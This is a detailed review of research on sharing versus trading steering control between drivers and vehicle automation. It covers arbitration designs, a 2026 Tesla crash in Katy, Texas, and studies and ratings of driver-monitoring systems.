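David Abbink and his Delft colleague J. C. F. de Winter argued about sharing versus trading control in front of their students for about ten years. De Winter and colleagues turned the debate into an article in which Abbink defends sharing, De Winter defends trading, and Sebastiaan Petermeijer looks for common ground.

Abbink's central claim is that the six pitfalls of automation come from trading control, not from automation itself. He accepts that trading control works in airliners, but pilots are carefully selected and trained, work in pairs and usually have far more time to react. Most drivers are amateurs, and conditions on the road can change within a second. He argues that drivers should feel what the automation is doing all the time if the law holds them responsible for its failures. He compares this to riding a horse, where rider and animal learn each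 other's limits through touch. De Winter replied that horse riding is difficult and has a high rate of injury.

Abbink cited a 2008 simulator experiment in which the automation failed without warning just before a curve. Drivers who had been sharing the steering with the automation stayed in their lane, while all those who had been supervising it ran off the road. De Winter questioned how often real drivers would face a complete sensor failure at the worst possible moment without knowing the system's limits. He added that when such failures do happen, investigators study them and engineers can fix the cause.

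De Winter also argued that sharing control does little for ordinary driving. On a narrow simulated road, drivers averaged 8.7 cm from the centre of the lane when steering alone and 7.4 cm with haptic help. They also drove faster with help, at 113.3 km/h instead of 105.7 km/h. The researchers could prevent this by weakening the help above a set speed, but De Winter would rather have the car limit its speed directly. He said that if the goal is to stay in the centre of the lane, automation does it better without a person.

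His best numbers concern emergency steering around a pedestrian. In a simulator study, the automation avoided every collision when it worked properly, because it disconnected the steering wheel and the driver could not interfere. When drivers shared control, some collided even though the automation was steering correctly. De Winter used the results to estimate what would happen in 1,000 emergencies if the automation steered correctly in 99% of them and into oncoming traffic in the other 1%:

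| Who steers | Expected collisions |
|---|---|
| Automation alone | 10 |
| Driver and automation, strong guidance | 55 |
| Driver and automation, weak guidance | 228 |

The estimate supports trading control in an emergency, but it leaves out collisions that automation could cause during the rest of the drive, such as by swerving on a clear road. Automation alone prevents 45 more collisions per 1,000 emergencies than strong guidance does. That advantage disappears if, over the distance in which those emergencies occur, its errors on ordinary roads cause 45 collisions that a driver sharing the wheel would have prevented. Nobody in the debate had figures for how often such collisions happen.

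Abbink and De Winter also disagreed about whether automatic emergency braking belongs in the argument. Abbink excluded it because it acts only at the last moment and nobody relies on it for routine driving. De Winter accused him of choosing a definition that left out the best example of successful traded control. Abbink does agree that trading control is best once automation is reliable enough for the manufacturer to take responsibility while it is on. They differ most over cars that still leave responsibility with the driver.

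### Comparing both on the same automation

A fair comparison of shared and traded control has to use the same automation for both, so that only the driver's role changes. Few researchers have made one. Van Dintel and colleagues compared haptic shared control with traded control for the frequent handovers expected at Level 3, using a simulator made by Cruden, the company that published *SAE Level-3 Automation* (2021). In a test-track study that de Winter and colleagues describe, the automation steered uncomfortably close to a parked car. Under traded control, drivers switched the automation off by taking over, whereas under shared control they corrected it while it stayed on. They preferred shared control, even though they had to push against the motor.

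*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison. The participants were 24 drivers aged 23 to 36, mostly students and researchers at Delft University of Technology. Each wore a virtual reality headset and held a motorised steering wheel. The simulated car travelled at a fixed 50 km/h along a two-lane rural road, overtaking slower vehicles while others approached. The drivers could steer but not brake or accelerate.

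Each person made one trip without automation, then four with shared control and four with traded control in random order. On every automated trip, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, as if its sensors had missed the motorcycle. The researchers had told the drivers that the automation might cause collisions and that they had to intervene.

Under shared control, the driver's and the automation's torques both acted on the wheel throughout. Under traded control, the automation stopped applying torque as soon as the driver applied more than 0.2 N·m. It began to resume control gradually once the driver's torque had stayed below that threshold for more than a second. The threshold is low, equal to the torque the automation would apply for an error of 2 degrees with the illustrative K of 0.1.

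| Measure | Traded control compared with shared control | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time to the failure | 1.33 standard deviations longer | below 0.001 |
| Driver's peak steering torque | 0.57 standard deviations higher | below 0.001 |
| Shortest time to collision with the motorcycle | 0.35 standard deviations shorter | 0.03 |
| Torque conflict over the trip | No detected difference | 0.42 |

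Time to collision is how long the car would take to hit the motorcycle if neither changed course, so longer is safer. Drivers sharing control therefore reacted sooner, used less force and kept a larger margin. The difference in reaction time may be partly due to how it was measured, because the researchers timed the driver's response from the start of torque conflict under shared control and from the change of authority under traded control. They detected no difference in how smoothly the car moved, how often drivers reversed the steering or how far they departed from the planned path.

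George and colleagues expected less torque conflict under shared control than under traded control but did not find it, possibly because the motor stops applying torque when the driver intervenes in traded control but continues in shared control. Weaker but longer conflict could add up to the same amount over a whole trip.

After each automated trip, the drivers answered seven questions on a scale from 1 to 10, most of them based on four properties of meaningful human control. They rated shared control higher for having enough control, understanding the car, working with it, safety and trust. These comparisons were exploratory, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. Drivers felt highly responsible in both modes, with no significant difference.

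The researchers had also predicted 15 links between what drivers did and how they felt, but the data supported only one. The more the driver and motor pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood their intentions. The car followed a recorded path and did not adapt, so a well-tuned wheel can apparently make people feel understood even when the car has no understanding of their intentions.

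In another result that went against the prediction, drivers who reacted later felt more in control, perhaps because a late correction has to be larger and so feels more decisive. This is a reason not to judge a system by asking people whether they feel in control.

The drivers' comments help explain the ratings. Several liked having continuous access to the wheel under shared control, and some found it hard to readjust after an abrupt takeover under traded control. But in both modes, a force against the driver's intention felt like control being taken away. One driver felt less responsible when the wheel seemed to force a move under shared control, and another when not physically steering under traded control.

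George and colleagues present the results as preliminary evidence for their way of measuring control, not as general findings about drivers. Their traded control had no warnings or takeover requests, and their shared control could not adapt its path, so better versions of either might change the result. The drivers faced no real danger and spent only about 14 minutes on the main trips, too little time to become complacent. The experiment also favoured the human, because the automation always failed and the driver could see the motorcycle. A fair test of De Winter's argument would include hazards that the car detects but the driver misses.

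### When the guidance fails or disappears

De Winter began criticising continuous guidance in 2011, in work with Dodou. For road safety, performance on an ordinary road matters less than what happens when the driver and motor steer differently in a dangerous situation, when the guidance is wrong, or when it suddenly stops. A driver who has learned to steer with a motor's help may keep steering the same way after the help stops. Continuous guidance might also weaken the skills needed to drive without it.

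Abbink expects the opposite, since a driver who shares control never stops steering. But research on learning movements suggests that physically guiding people does not help them learn and may hinder them. De Winter and colleagues concede that nobody knows whether sharing or trading control erodes driving skill more. De Winter thinks sharing could be worse, because drivers would keep switching between an ordinary car and one whose steering feels different.

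The racing coach study suggests that how guidance ends matters. Shen and colleagues compared reducing the motor's help as each learner improved with giving full help throughout training and giving no help. Learners whose help faded performed better and more consistently than the other two groups. This was deliberate training for a demanding task, so it does not show that an ordinary commuter would keep their skills. But instead of guiding constantly, designers could let the driver do more of the steering when conditions are easy.

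Alternatively, the automation can warn or help only when the car leaves a safe range. The driver gets more practice and notices an occasional force more easily than a constant one. During the rest of the trip, however, the driver no longer feels what the automation is about to do, and that feedback was Abbink's reason for sharing control.

Hands on the wheel do not guarantee attention either. Petermeijer warned that long use of haptic guidance could leave drivers physically engaged but inattentive. In a study summarised in *Buzz Buzz* (Pandey, 2021), drivers who felt their distance from the car ahead through the accelerator pedal chose CD tracks faster in critical situations than drivers without this help, while keeping the same distance. They were no less safe in that test, but the result suggests that people may use the attention freed by guidance for something other than the road.

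### Where sharing and trading fit

Petermeijer thought both of his colleagues had chosen their evidence selectively. He saw little proof for Abbink's claim that sharing the steering with the car keeps drivers mentally engaged. He also argued that De Winter could not justify automation by counting crashes caused by human error, because the law makes drivers responsible for almost everything a working car does.

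Petermeijer's compromise, which de Winter and colleagues describe, depends on how complex the surroundings are. On a simple road, such as a motorway with clear markings, the automation can usually detect a problem early and give the driver plenty of time. Traded control works well there, provided the car can bring itself to safety. Shared control suits moderately complex surroundings, where failures are harder to predict and leave less time, because a driver who is already steering can correct them faster. In the most complex places, such as crowded city centres, Petermeijer expected even shared control to switch off and leave the driver to steer alone.

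He presented this as a hypothesis and expected the boundaries to move as automation improved. They have moved a long way since 2022, as Waymo's record on city streets shows. His compromise is therefore most useful for private cars that still rely on a responsible driver. For those cars, the case for sharing control at motorway speed depends on how much warning the automation can give.

Haptic guidance is also better suited to some decisions than others. In lane keeping, the driver and the motor usually steer in nearly the same way, and a small force can correct the difference. Overtaking is harder because a compromise between staying behind and going past is worse than either. De Winter pointed out that if the software tries to change lanes and the driver does not want to, they will push against each other. Lane-keeping assistance already lets drivers correct the steering without switching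 the system off, but this does not determine whether the driver or the software decides to overtake.

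## Sharing decisions about manoeuvres

A car catching up with a lorry on a motorway can change lanes or slow down, and the driver may prefer one option while the software selects the other. In co-decision, the driver and the software choose the manoeuvre jointly. Since there is no safe compromise between overtaking and staying behind, they need a rule for whose choice applies when the two differ.

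Wang, Na and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control*, distinguish sharing at the "servo level", where the car combines two steering inputs, from sharing at the "task level", where the driver gives the automation whole subtasks. Their example of task-level sharing is a driver who switches on adaptive cruise control and keeps steering. Co-decision goes further than such delegation because the software selects its own preferred option and the driver can respond to it.

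### One overtaking decision, step by step

The most detailed framework comes from a group mostly at RWTH Aachen University. *Joint Decision Making and Cooperative Driver-Vehicle Interaction during Critical Driving Situations* (Altendorf, Weßel et al., 2016) uses the example of a car gaining on slower traffic in the right-hand lane.

The driver and the software first assess the scene separately. The driver sees the gap shrinking, while the software measures it and calculates the time to collision. A car travelling at 110 km/h, 100 metres behind a lorry doing 80 km/h, would reach it in 12 seconds. People judge this time well enough without arithmetic, but they are slower to notice when the closing speed changes.

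The driver and the software then each select a preferred manoeuvre. The software rates every manoeuvre that the road and traffic rules allow, taking into account other vehicles and how much risk the driver will accept. If engineers have made it cautious, it may rate staying behind the lorry above passing, even when the driver wants to pass.

The car can then display its planned path alongside the alternatives, so a driver who wonders why overtaking is not an option may look again and find a car in the blind spot. The driver responds mainly through the steering wheel, and the system measures the direction, force and speed of the movement.

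Software called the interaction mediator picks the manoeuvre with the most combined support from the driver and the automation, unless the automation has a reason to block it. As an invented example, suppose the automation scores staying in lane at 0.7 and overtaking at 0.3. If the driver steers firmly left, the mediator might register 0.9 for overtaking and 0.1 for staying, so overtaking wins by 1.2 to 0.8. If the driver only nudges the wheel and the scores are 0.6 and 0.4, staying wins by 1.1 to 0.9. The result depends heavily on how the engineer converts steering force into a score, and a confident driver would get the same score as one who is merely strong.

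The decision may also have to be revisited partway through a manoeuvre. If the vehicle ahead brakes sharply while the car is changing lanes, the driver has to watch both that vehicle and a fast car coming up behind in the next lane. The car's sensors can monitor both at once and a person cannot, so the software's assessment is most valuable at this moment, but there is almost no time to discuss it. Altendorf and colleagues therefore want the two sides to share information early and the mediator to decide alone in an emergency. The mediator might brake for a driver who is too slow, or let the driver's input through when cruise control has not reacted to a stopped car. If one side wants to turn left at a junction and the other right, the mediator has to choose one and rule out going straight on.

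This lets the mediator make the final decision, whereas the guidelines that Abbink and colleagues started from leave it to the person. Altendorf and colleagues built their system in a driving simulator but reported no test results, so they have shown how a joint decision could work but not that it is a better one.

### The horse and the rider

H-Mode, which some of the same researchers developed, models the car on a horse. A rider can hold the reins tightly and direct every step, or loosen them and let the horse find its footing. In *Mediating the Interaction between Human and Automation during the Arbitration Processes*, Baltzer, Altendorf and colleagues describe a prototype that replaces the steering wheel and pedals with a side-stick. Sensors in the stick measure how firmly the driver grips it, and the grip selects the mode.

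| Mode | Driver's grip | Who chooses the manoeuvre | Who steers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tight Rein | Firm | Driver | Mostly the driver, with the automation adding, for example, 30% of the steering angle |
| Loose Rein | Light | Driver, by a gesture on the stick | Mostly the automation |
| Secured Rein | Hands off | Automation | Automation |

To overtake in Loose Rein, the driver pushes the stick to the left. The car treats the push as a request to change lanes and shows the new path on the windscreen, so the driver can correct a misunderstanding before it matters.

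In H-Mode, the driver and the car can each override the other, depending on what the driver does and how close the danger is. If the driver presses the button for Tight Rein without holding the stick, the car gives a warning and keeps control, because otherwise nobody would be steering. If the car is closing fast on an obstacle and the driver does nothing, the stick ticks, then vibrates, then pushes back with growing force. Finally, the car disconnects the driver and brakes or swerves by itself. But a driver who steers, brakes or accelerates hard in an emergency gets most of the control back.

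Twenty people aged 19 to 34 tried the prototype on a simulated three-lane motorway. They were most comfortable with how Loose Rein divided control, rating it 6.1 out of 7, which the researchers had not expected. Participants felt safer than in Tight Rein and enjoyed being more involved than in Secured Rein. They rated their awareness of the current mode at 5.35 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.93. Some were evidently unsure which mode they were in, which matters because the same push can be a steering input in one mode and a request in another.

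The ratings measure opinion, not safety, and came from people who had ten minutes of training between drives. Lives would depend on the scheme for disconnecting the driver, which Baltzer and colleagues said still needed experiments.

### Driving by command

Conduct-by-Wire, from the Technical University of Darmstadt, lets the driver choose a manoeuvre from a menu, such as a lane change to the left, which the car then carries out. Franz (2014), in *Entwicklung und Evaluation eines Interaktionskonzepts zur manöverbasierten Führung von Fahrzeugen*, explains how researchers chose the manoeuvres for the menu. They showed people videos of traffic from the driver's seat and asked them to name each decision the driver made. People named lane changes and turns, but they expected the car to follow the road, brake and pull away without a command. The driver can also set the speed, the gap to the vehicle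 ahead and the position within the lane.

The driver and the car share the work according to what each does better. Both look for hazards. The car controls the steering and speed and makes decisions that follow fixed rules, while the driver makes the other decisions and watches for mistakes.

Drivers do not always decide in time, and a car approaching a fork in a motorway cannot simply stop. Conduct-by-Wire therefore defaults to following the priority road if the car is on one, and otherwise to going straight on. If neither is possible, the car stops in town but takes the rightmost path on country roads and motorways.

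The display greys out unavailable manoeuvres. If the driver orders a lane change and another car is in the way, the system keeps checking for up to 10 seconds and moves over if a gap opens. If none does, it drops the order, since the driver may have forgotten giving it.

In an earlier study that Franz summarises, 41 people drove 120 km of simulated motorway both with Conduct-by-Wire and with ordinary controls. They made 14% fewer lane changes by command (2,636) than by hand (3,068). They may have skipped pointless overtaking or found it tedious to order lane changes. With Conduct-by-Wire, they spent more time looking at the input device, a touchscreen in the middle of the steering wheel, but about as long looking at the road, the interior mirror and traffic signs. They scored Conduct-by-Wire 75 out of 100 for usability and ordinary driving 70, which was not a significant difference.

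Franz then tested other ways of giving orders. The touchscreen took drivers' eyes off the road more than hand gestures or pieDrive, a semicircular menu projected on the windscreen, but it led to fewer input errors. PieDrive did best overall on the motorway, and Franz later developed it for country roads and towns. Franz did not cover safety or measured workload in the dissertation, and assumed that the automation could carry out every order.

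The answers about when people would use Conduct-by-Wire are less encouraging. In focus groups and an online survey of 118 people, participants said they would use it on routine trips, and also when they were tired or distracted, such as on the drive home from a party at night. But the design relies on the driver to spot the car's mistakes, so people wanted it when they would be worst at spotting them. *User acceptance of cooperative maneuverbased driving*, which summarises three studies, found that almost everyone was willing to use it for tasks such as commuting, but some drivers would not use such a system at all.

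In Conduct-by-Wire, touching the brake or turning the wheel switched the whole system off. In more recent systems such as Mercedes-Benz's MB.Drive Assist Pro and BMW's Symbiotic Drive, driver input does not necessarily end the assistance. A driver can move further away from a lorry, for example, without a full handover, which some participants in the experiment by George and colleagues found hard to adjust to. The driver still has to know whether the car will return to its original plan afterwards.

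### Four rules for settling a disagreement

These designs combine four basic rules. The trials of H-Mode and Conduct-by-Wire did not compare these rules, so the drawbacks below are inferred from how each one works.

| Rule | What happens when overtaking | Time | Workload | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver confirms | Car proposes a lane change and waits for a yes | Every manoeuvre waits for the driver | High, with an answer needed each time | Driver says yes out of habit |
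| Driver may veto | Car announces a lane change and makes it after a few seconds unless the driver objects | A fixed wait | Moderate, since the driver checks every plan but rarely acts | Car treats an inattentive driver's silence as consent |
| Automation acts unless stopped | Car starts at once and the driver can interrupt | No wait | Low, then suddenly high | Driver reverses a half-finished lane change |
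| Automation may refuse | Driver steers left and the car stays in its lane | No wait, unless the refusal is wrong | Low, if the driver understands why | A sensor error blocks a necessary swerve |

At motorway speed, the gap that the software proposed to use may have gone by the time the driver confirms. In three seconds, a car doing 110 km/h gets 25 metres closer to a lorry doing 80 km/h. A second car coming up the left lane at 170 km/h, which is legal on parts of the German autobahn, gets 50 metres closer to the first. A car that asks for confirmation must therefore check again afterwards and be able to refuse, so the first rule does not work safely without the fourth.

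The rules also differ in what happens when the driver does nothing. If the car needs the driver's approval to change lanes, an inattentive driver stays behind the lorry and loses a minute. Under a veto rule, the car changes lanes unless the driver objects, so an inattentive driver lets it go ahead with nobody checking. This is safe only if the automation can change lanes safely on its own. In that case, the veto mainly lets the driver express a preference, for example for a quieter journey.

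Another problem with refusal is that most overrides are sensible. Suppose drivers overrule the car 1,000 times and are dangerously wrong in 10 of them. Software that blocks 90% of the dangerous overrides and only 2% of the sensible ones would stop 9 dangerous overrides and about 20 sensible ones, so roughly two-thirds of its refusals would be mistakes. That may still be worthwhile if a mistaken refusal only delays the driver slightly, as when the car postpones a lane change. Refusal is much harder to justify if the driver was braking for a child the sensors missed.

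The best rule therefore depends on the manoeuvre. Confirmation suits overtaking, which is optional and can usually wait, but emergency braking should happen at once because delay would defeat its purpose. Refusal makes most sense for inputs that increase danger and are rarely urgent, such as steering into an occupied lane.

### Letting the fitter side lead

A car could let either the driver or the automation take the lead, depending on which is fitter at the time, instead of following a rule fixed in advance. The European Commission co-funded the Mediator project to develop this idea between 2019 and 2023. *How to navigate the intermediate levels of vehicle automation?* (Van Nes, Christoph and van Schagen, 2025) describes the project's central concept, a chart with the driver's fitness on one axis and the automation's on the other.

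| | Driver fit | Driver unfit |
|---|---|---|
| **Automation fit** | Driver chooses who drives, or they share control | Automation takes over or offers to |
| **Automation unfit** | Driver drives | Car stops safely |

Driver fitness here means the driver's current ability to drive, which depends on alertness, attention and physical and emotional state. A car might estimate these from eye movements, head position and posture. The automation's fitness depends on how well its sensors, data processing and actuators are working and whether the car is inside its operational design domain. The Mediator software would compare both with the current and near-future demands of the road, because a driver fit enough for an empty motorway may not be fit enough for roadworks. It would rate the driver and the automation each as sufficient, degraded or insufficient, and allow for its own uncertainty.

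If the driver is reading a message as the car approaches the lorry, Mediator would not ask for a decision about overtaking. It could let the automation drive, or prompt the driver with increasing insistence. Van Nes and colleagues prefer gradual prompts over cutting off a phone call, because drivers would find the interruption frustrating. They also want the car to show a "time budget", meaning how long the driver can safely attend to something else.

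A similar proposal puts numbers on the idea. Halin, Devue and Van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *DEV*, score the driver's and the vehicle's shortfalls from 0 (none) to 1 (total) and combine them for a given road environment:

cumulative deficit = vehicle deficit + driver deficit − 1

A negative result means that the driver and vehicle have capacity to spare, and a positive one means that they cannot manage the drive even together. A half-distracted driver (a deficit of 0.5) with good automation (0.3) gives −0.2. If fog raises the vehicle's deficit to 0.7, the result is +0.2 and the car should find somewhere to stop.

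Adding the driver's capabilities to the software's assumes that each covers what the other lacks. Halin and colleagues make this explicit by assuming perfect cooperation. But fog can obscure the view of both drivers and cameras, and a driver and software that can each handle half the task may both be unable to handle the same half.

Both schemes also depend on the automation correctly assessing its own fitness. A mediator relying on the Tesla software that failed to warn drivers in fog would have rated that software fit and left it in charge. Fitness also cannot settle every disagreement, since the driver and the automation may both be fit but differ on whether passing a lorry is worthwhile.

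Neither proposal is ready for use in a car. Van Nes and colleagues report promising studies of some components but say that researchers still have to define the thresholds for degraded performance and validate the whole concept. Halin and colleagues leave open how to calculate their scores.

### The override in Katy, Texas

The argument for always giving the human the final decision is that software makes mistakes and a person must be able to correct them. A crash on 19 June 2026 raised the opposite question of whether software should be able to correct a person. A Tesla Model 3 was travelling down a residential street in Katy, Texas, with supervised Full Self-Driving engaged. The street has a 30 mph limit and ends at a junction where drivers must turn right. The car went straight on into a house at more than 70 mph and killed a 76-year-old woman.

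The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its first findings on 15 July. According to the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), data from the car show that the driver overrode the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down. Fortune (2026) took this to suggest that the software was not to blame. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, and the woman's family has sued both Tesla and the driver, according to ABC13 Houston's *Tesla driver manually overrode FSD, reached speeds of more than 70 mph* (2026).

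It is unclear whether the driver made any decision. The driver told police that an assistance system had been on and, according to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*, described passing out. The driver's phone contained searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough", which would fit someone who wanted to go faster. The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026) quotes a Tesla executive as saying that the accelerator was still pressed after the impact. That is consistent with a driver who was unconscious, was reckless, or had mistaken the accelerator for the brake.

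The car treated the pedal as an instruction in any case. A confirmation rule would have held the speed near the limit until the driver repeated the request, perhaps by releasing the pedal and pressing it again. An unconscious driver could not have done that, and a driver with a foot on the wrong pedal might have noticed the mistake. A driver determined to speed would have repeated the request and exceeded the limit. A refusal rule could have stopped all three, provided the software recognised the danger.

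The crash strongly supports limiting some driver inputs, but it is a much weaker argument for letting the software override the driver in general, because a driver in fog may see a hazard that the software cannot detect. The brake and accelerator need different rules because pressing the brake by mistake usually slows the car, while pressing the accelerator by mistake adds energy to any collision that follows. A designer could let the driver brake at any time but limit acceleration where the road is about to end.

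Timing makes even that limit difficult. H-Mode would give control to a driver who accelerated hard and take it back as an obstacle came close. On a dry road, a car braking at 8 metres per second squared needs about 11 metres to stop from 30 mph but 61 metres from 70 mph. A car accelerating at 5 metres per second squared goes from 30 to 70 mph in under four seconds. To prevent a crash like the one in Katy, the software would have to resist the accelerator while the house was still some way off, when the driver could still have had a good reason to press it.

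## Keeping a driver ready to supervise and take over

Under traded control, a Level 2 driver has to notice the car's mistakes without a prompt, while a Level 3 driver has to return to driving when prompted. Supervision usually fails because the driver gradually stops watching. A takeover can fail when a driver who has been doing something else, such as reading an email, takes the wheel before understanding what is happening on the road.

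### How a car judges attention

No car on sale can detect what a driver is thinking. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) explain in *Finding windows of opportunity* that cars infer attention from behaviour, mainly from where the driver is looking and where their hands are.

A torque sensor in the steering detects turning force, so it doesn't register a hand resting still on the rim but can register a weight hanging from one side. A capacitive sensor detects touch, so it registers the resting hand, but a driver can touch the wheel while reading a phone.

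*Safe co-drivership with AVs requires advanced Human-Vehicle Interaction and Driver Monitoring Systems* (2024), an article from the Dutch research organisation TNO, reports that most current driver monitoring systems use cameras, often with near-infrared light. The cameras track the driver's eyes or, more crudely, the direction of the head. Developers are also trying 3D cameras and seat belts that measure heart rate and breathing. TNO's Jan Souman warns that most systems suit drivers of average size in common situations and may misjudge someone who sits differently or drives in difficult light. Misjudging the driver is more serious at Level 3, where the car could hand control to a sleeping person it has classed as awake.

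When the expected signal disappears, the car starts a sequence of warnings. Mueller and colleagues recorded this one in a 2020 Tesla Model 3 with Autopilot:

| Stage | What the driver sees | What the driver hears | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small grey icon of hands on a wheel, an instruction to turn the wheel slightly, a flashing blue light | Nothing | Keeps driving |
| 2 | Icon turns red, light flashes faster | One short burst of tone | Keeps driving |
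| 3 | Light flashes faster still | Two short bursts | Keeps driving |
| 4 | Large red icon in the centre of the display | Continuous tone | Slows down and refuses Autopilot for the rest of the drive |

Warnings to the driver escalate in stages, though the car can skip some. Designers make the first warnings gentle because a sudden alarm annoys drivers and might startle them into swerving. They then add sound because a driver looking away from the screen won't see an icon. In the last stage, for drivers who have collapsed or are ignoring the warnings, the car slows to a stop. Most cars keep steering within the lane as they slow down, and some call for help, since a car stopped in a live lane can cause a crash.

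Drivers can defeat each part of a driver-monitoring system. In the Autopilot study, they could clear a warning without looking at the road by nudging the wheel, tapping the indicator stalk or turning a dial. Some owners hang weights on the wheel. Drivers can also cover the camera lens, and a hat or sunglasses may hide their eyes. A careful designer would therefore make the car respond to a blocked camera as it would to an inattentive driver.

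### What drivers do after a few weeks

The Autopilot study followed 14 people, 12 of them men, who had never used partial automation. Each received half an hour of instruction in a parked car and an hour on the road, then drove the Tesla for a month. Autopilot did not yet use the car's driver-facing camera to monitor attention.

IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that volunteers drove just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. In about half of these warnings, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but apparently wasn't moving it enough. A driver who gets a false alarm every few miles has good reason to see the warning as a chore.

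The drivers usually responded within about three seconds. Only 72 warnings escalated, and 16 ended with the driver losing access to Autopilot. One driver caused 12 of those 16. Between the first and fourth weeks, the number of first-stage reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, and escalations fell by 64%.

As the month went on, video showed drivers looking away, taking both hands off the wheel and doing other things more often in the seconds around each warning, although escalations alone would have made the safeguard look effective. Drivers had learned how long they could ignore the road before the car did anything unpleasant. They had also learned to move the wheel, because Autopilot's safeguard rewarded it. Mueller and colleagues find the result somewhat encouraging because it shows that a safeguard can change behaviour quickly. The researchers analysed only the driving around warnings,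 so they could not measure inattention that never triggered one.

In a second study, *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) had 29 people drive Volvo S90s with Pilot Assist, another Level 2 system, for four weeks. The researchers measured how much of their motorway driving time the drivers spent on "visual-manual" tasks such as eating, grooming, handling a phone or using the car's controls. Volvo updated the software twice during the project, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups.

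| Group and period | Time on other tasks, driving manually | Time on other tasks, with Pilot Assist | Hours recorded with Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, weeks 1–2 | 12.1% | 5.7% | 1.6 |
| A, weeks 3–4 | 16.8% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| B, weeks 1–2 | 12.8% | 7.4% | 2.4 |
| B, weeks 3–4 | 9.6% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| C, weeks 1–2 | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.0 |
| C, weeks 3–4 | 18.7% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

Groups A and B began cautiously and then relaxed, which fits the idea that complacency takes time to develop. However, group B's figure of 24.7% comes from about 36 minutes of driving by ten people, so one driver eating a long breakfast at the wheel could have changed it. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* claimed, based on an earlier analysis of group A, that drivers were more than twice as likely to seem disengaged after a month. That claim and the first two rows of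 the table come from largely the same people, so they should not count as separate findings.

The results for group C are based on more data and are more worrying. From the start, these drivers were doing something other than driving for about a third of the time they used Pilot Assist. The difference from manual driving was statistically significant in the first two weeks but not in the last two. Group C also had newer software, drove more on motorways and had different training. The researchers told group C about the system's benefits, but told groups A and B mainly about its limits. The journal version, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (2025), suggests that heavy use on roads where the system works well may explain the early distraction. Nobody has tested whether the training made a difference, though the training would be easy to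 change.

These studies measured distraction, not how many of the automation's errors drivers missed, but they do show how hard it is to supervise the automation. By the earlier calculation, if the automation makes a dangerous error every 1,000 hours, the driver can miss only 1.6% of errors before the car becomes worse than ordinary driving. Suppose a driver is busy with something else a third of the time, as in group C, and catches every error the rest of the time. To stay within that limit, the driver would still have to catch about 95% of the errors that occurred while they were eating or using a phone.

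IIHS (2024) found little evidence in crash records that partial automation, which drivers must supervise, prevents crashes. Its president, David Harkey, compared the technology to conveniences such as power windows and heated seats. The clearest data come from older BMW and Nissan models, so better systems may prevent more crashes.

### How well the safeguards score

IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) covers 14 systems from nine carmakers. It rates one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor.

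The testers covered the camera lens, hid the driver's face, looked down and took their hands off the wheel. For hands-free systems they also held a foam block the size of a phone, to see whether the car detected that their hands were full. To do well, a car had to give two kinds of warning within 10 seconds of the driver disengaging. By 20 seconds it had to add a third kind or start slowing down, and by 35 seconds it had to start slowing down in any case. At 110 km/h, even a car with a top score could travel more than a kilometre unsupervised before it started to slow down.

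IIHS's *Partial automation safeguards* breaks down the results. These are six of the 14:

| System | Overall | Driver monitoring | Attention reminders | Emergency procedures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexus Teammate | Acceptable | Marginal | Good | Acceptable |
| GM Super Cruise | Marginal | Poor | Good | Good |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist with Navi-link | Marginal | Marginal | Acceptable | Marginal |
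| Ford BlueCruise | Poor | Acceptable | Good | Marginal |
| Tesla Full Self-Driving (beta) | Poor | Poor | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Volvo Pilot Assist | Poor | Poor | Poor | Marginal |

The overall rating also covers features such as whether the system works with seat belts unfastened. Lexus Teammate gave its first warnings after four seconds and began an emergency slowdown after 16. Two Genesis systems and a second Lexus system took no emergency action. No system performed well in every category, but each category had at least one that did, so carmakers could fix many of the faults with technology already on sale. IIHS still lists only these 14 systems, so the table is a poor guide to current software. The Tesla versions, for example, predate the company's December 2023 recall.

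A car can score well for driver monitoring and still fail to detect a distracted driver. Only Ford's two systems rated as high as acceptable for driver monitoring, and one of them was BlueCruise in the Mustang Mach-E. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* covers two crashes in 2024, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, in which Mach-Es using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at highway speed and three people died. Neither the drivers nor the automation braked or steered away. According to CNN (2026), investigators found that the monitoring had missed glances away from the road. Shepardson, reporting for Reuters, adds that Ford let drivers use the system at excessive speeds and switch off automatic emergency braking while using it. Ford pointed out that one of the drivers was drunk. Although drunk drivers also crash without automation, a car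 that offers to steer needs some way to recognise that its driver is drunk.

Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, grades assisted driving on two scores. Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving gradings* explains that "assistance competence" covers how well the system helps without encouraging the driver to rely on it too much, and "safety backup" covers what happens when the driver or the system fails. Carz (2025) reports these results from 2025:

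| Car | Assistance competence | Safety backup | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xpeng G9 | 71% | 71% | Good |
| Mazda CX-80 | 62% | 79% | Good |
| Volvo EX30 | 62% | 72% | Moderate |
| MG ZS | 65% | 62% | Moderate |

The EX30 showed important alerts only on its central screen, and its assistance stayed on even after repeated warnings to a driver whose hands were off the wheel. ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reports that the Tesla Model S also received a moderate grade.

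Euro NCAP now gives driver attention far more weight in its main safety ratings. Warnings about drowsiness and distraction used to earn a car up to two points. From 2026, driver monitoring and engagement are worth 25 points, according to Auto Express' *Euro NCAP car crash safety ratings get major four pronged shake*. ETSC's *Euro NCAP*, from a European road safety group, notes that cars can also score for recognising signs of drink or drugs. Carmakers design for these tests, so the change should put better cameras in more cars. It may not make drivers pay more attention, since the Tesla volunteers satisfied their car's monitoring without doing so.

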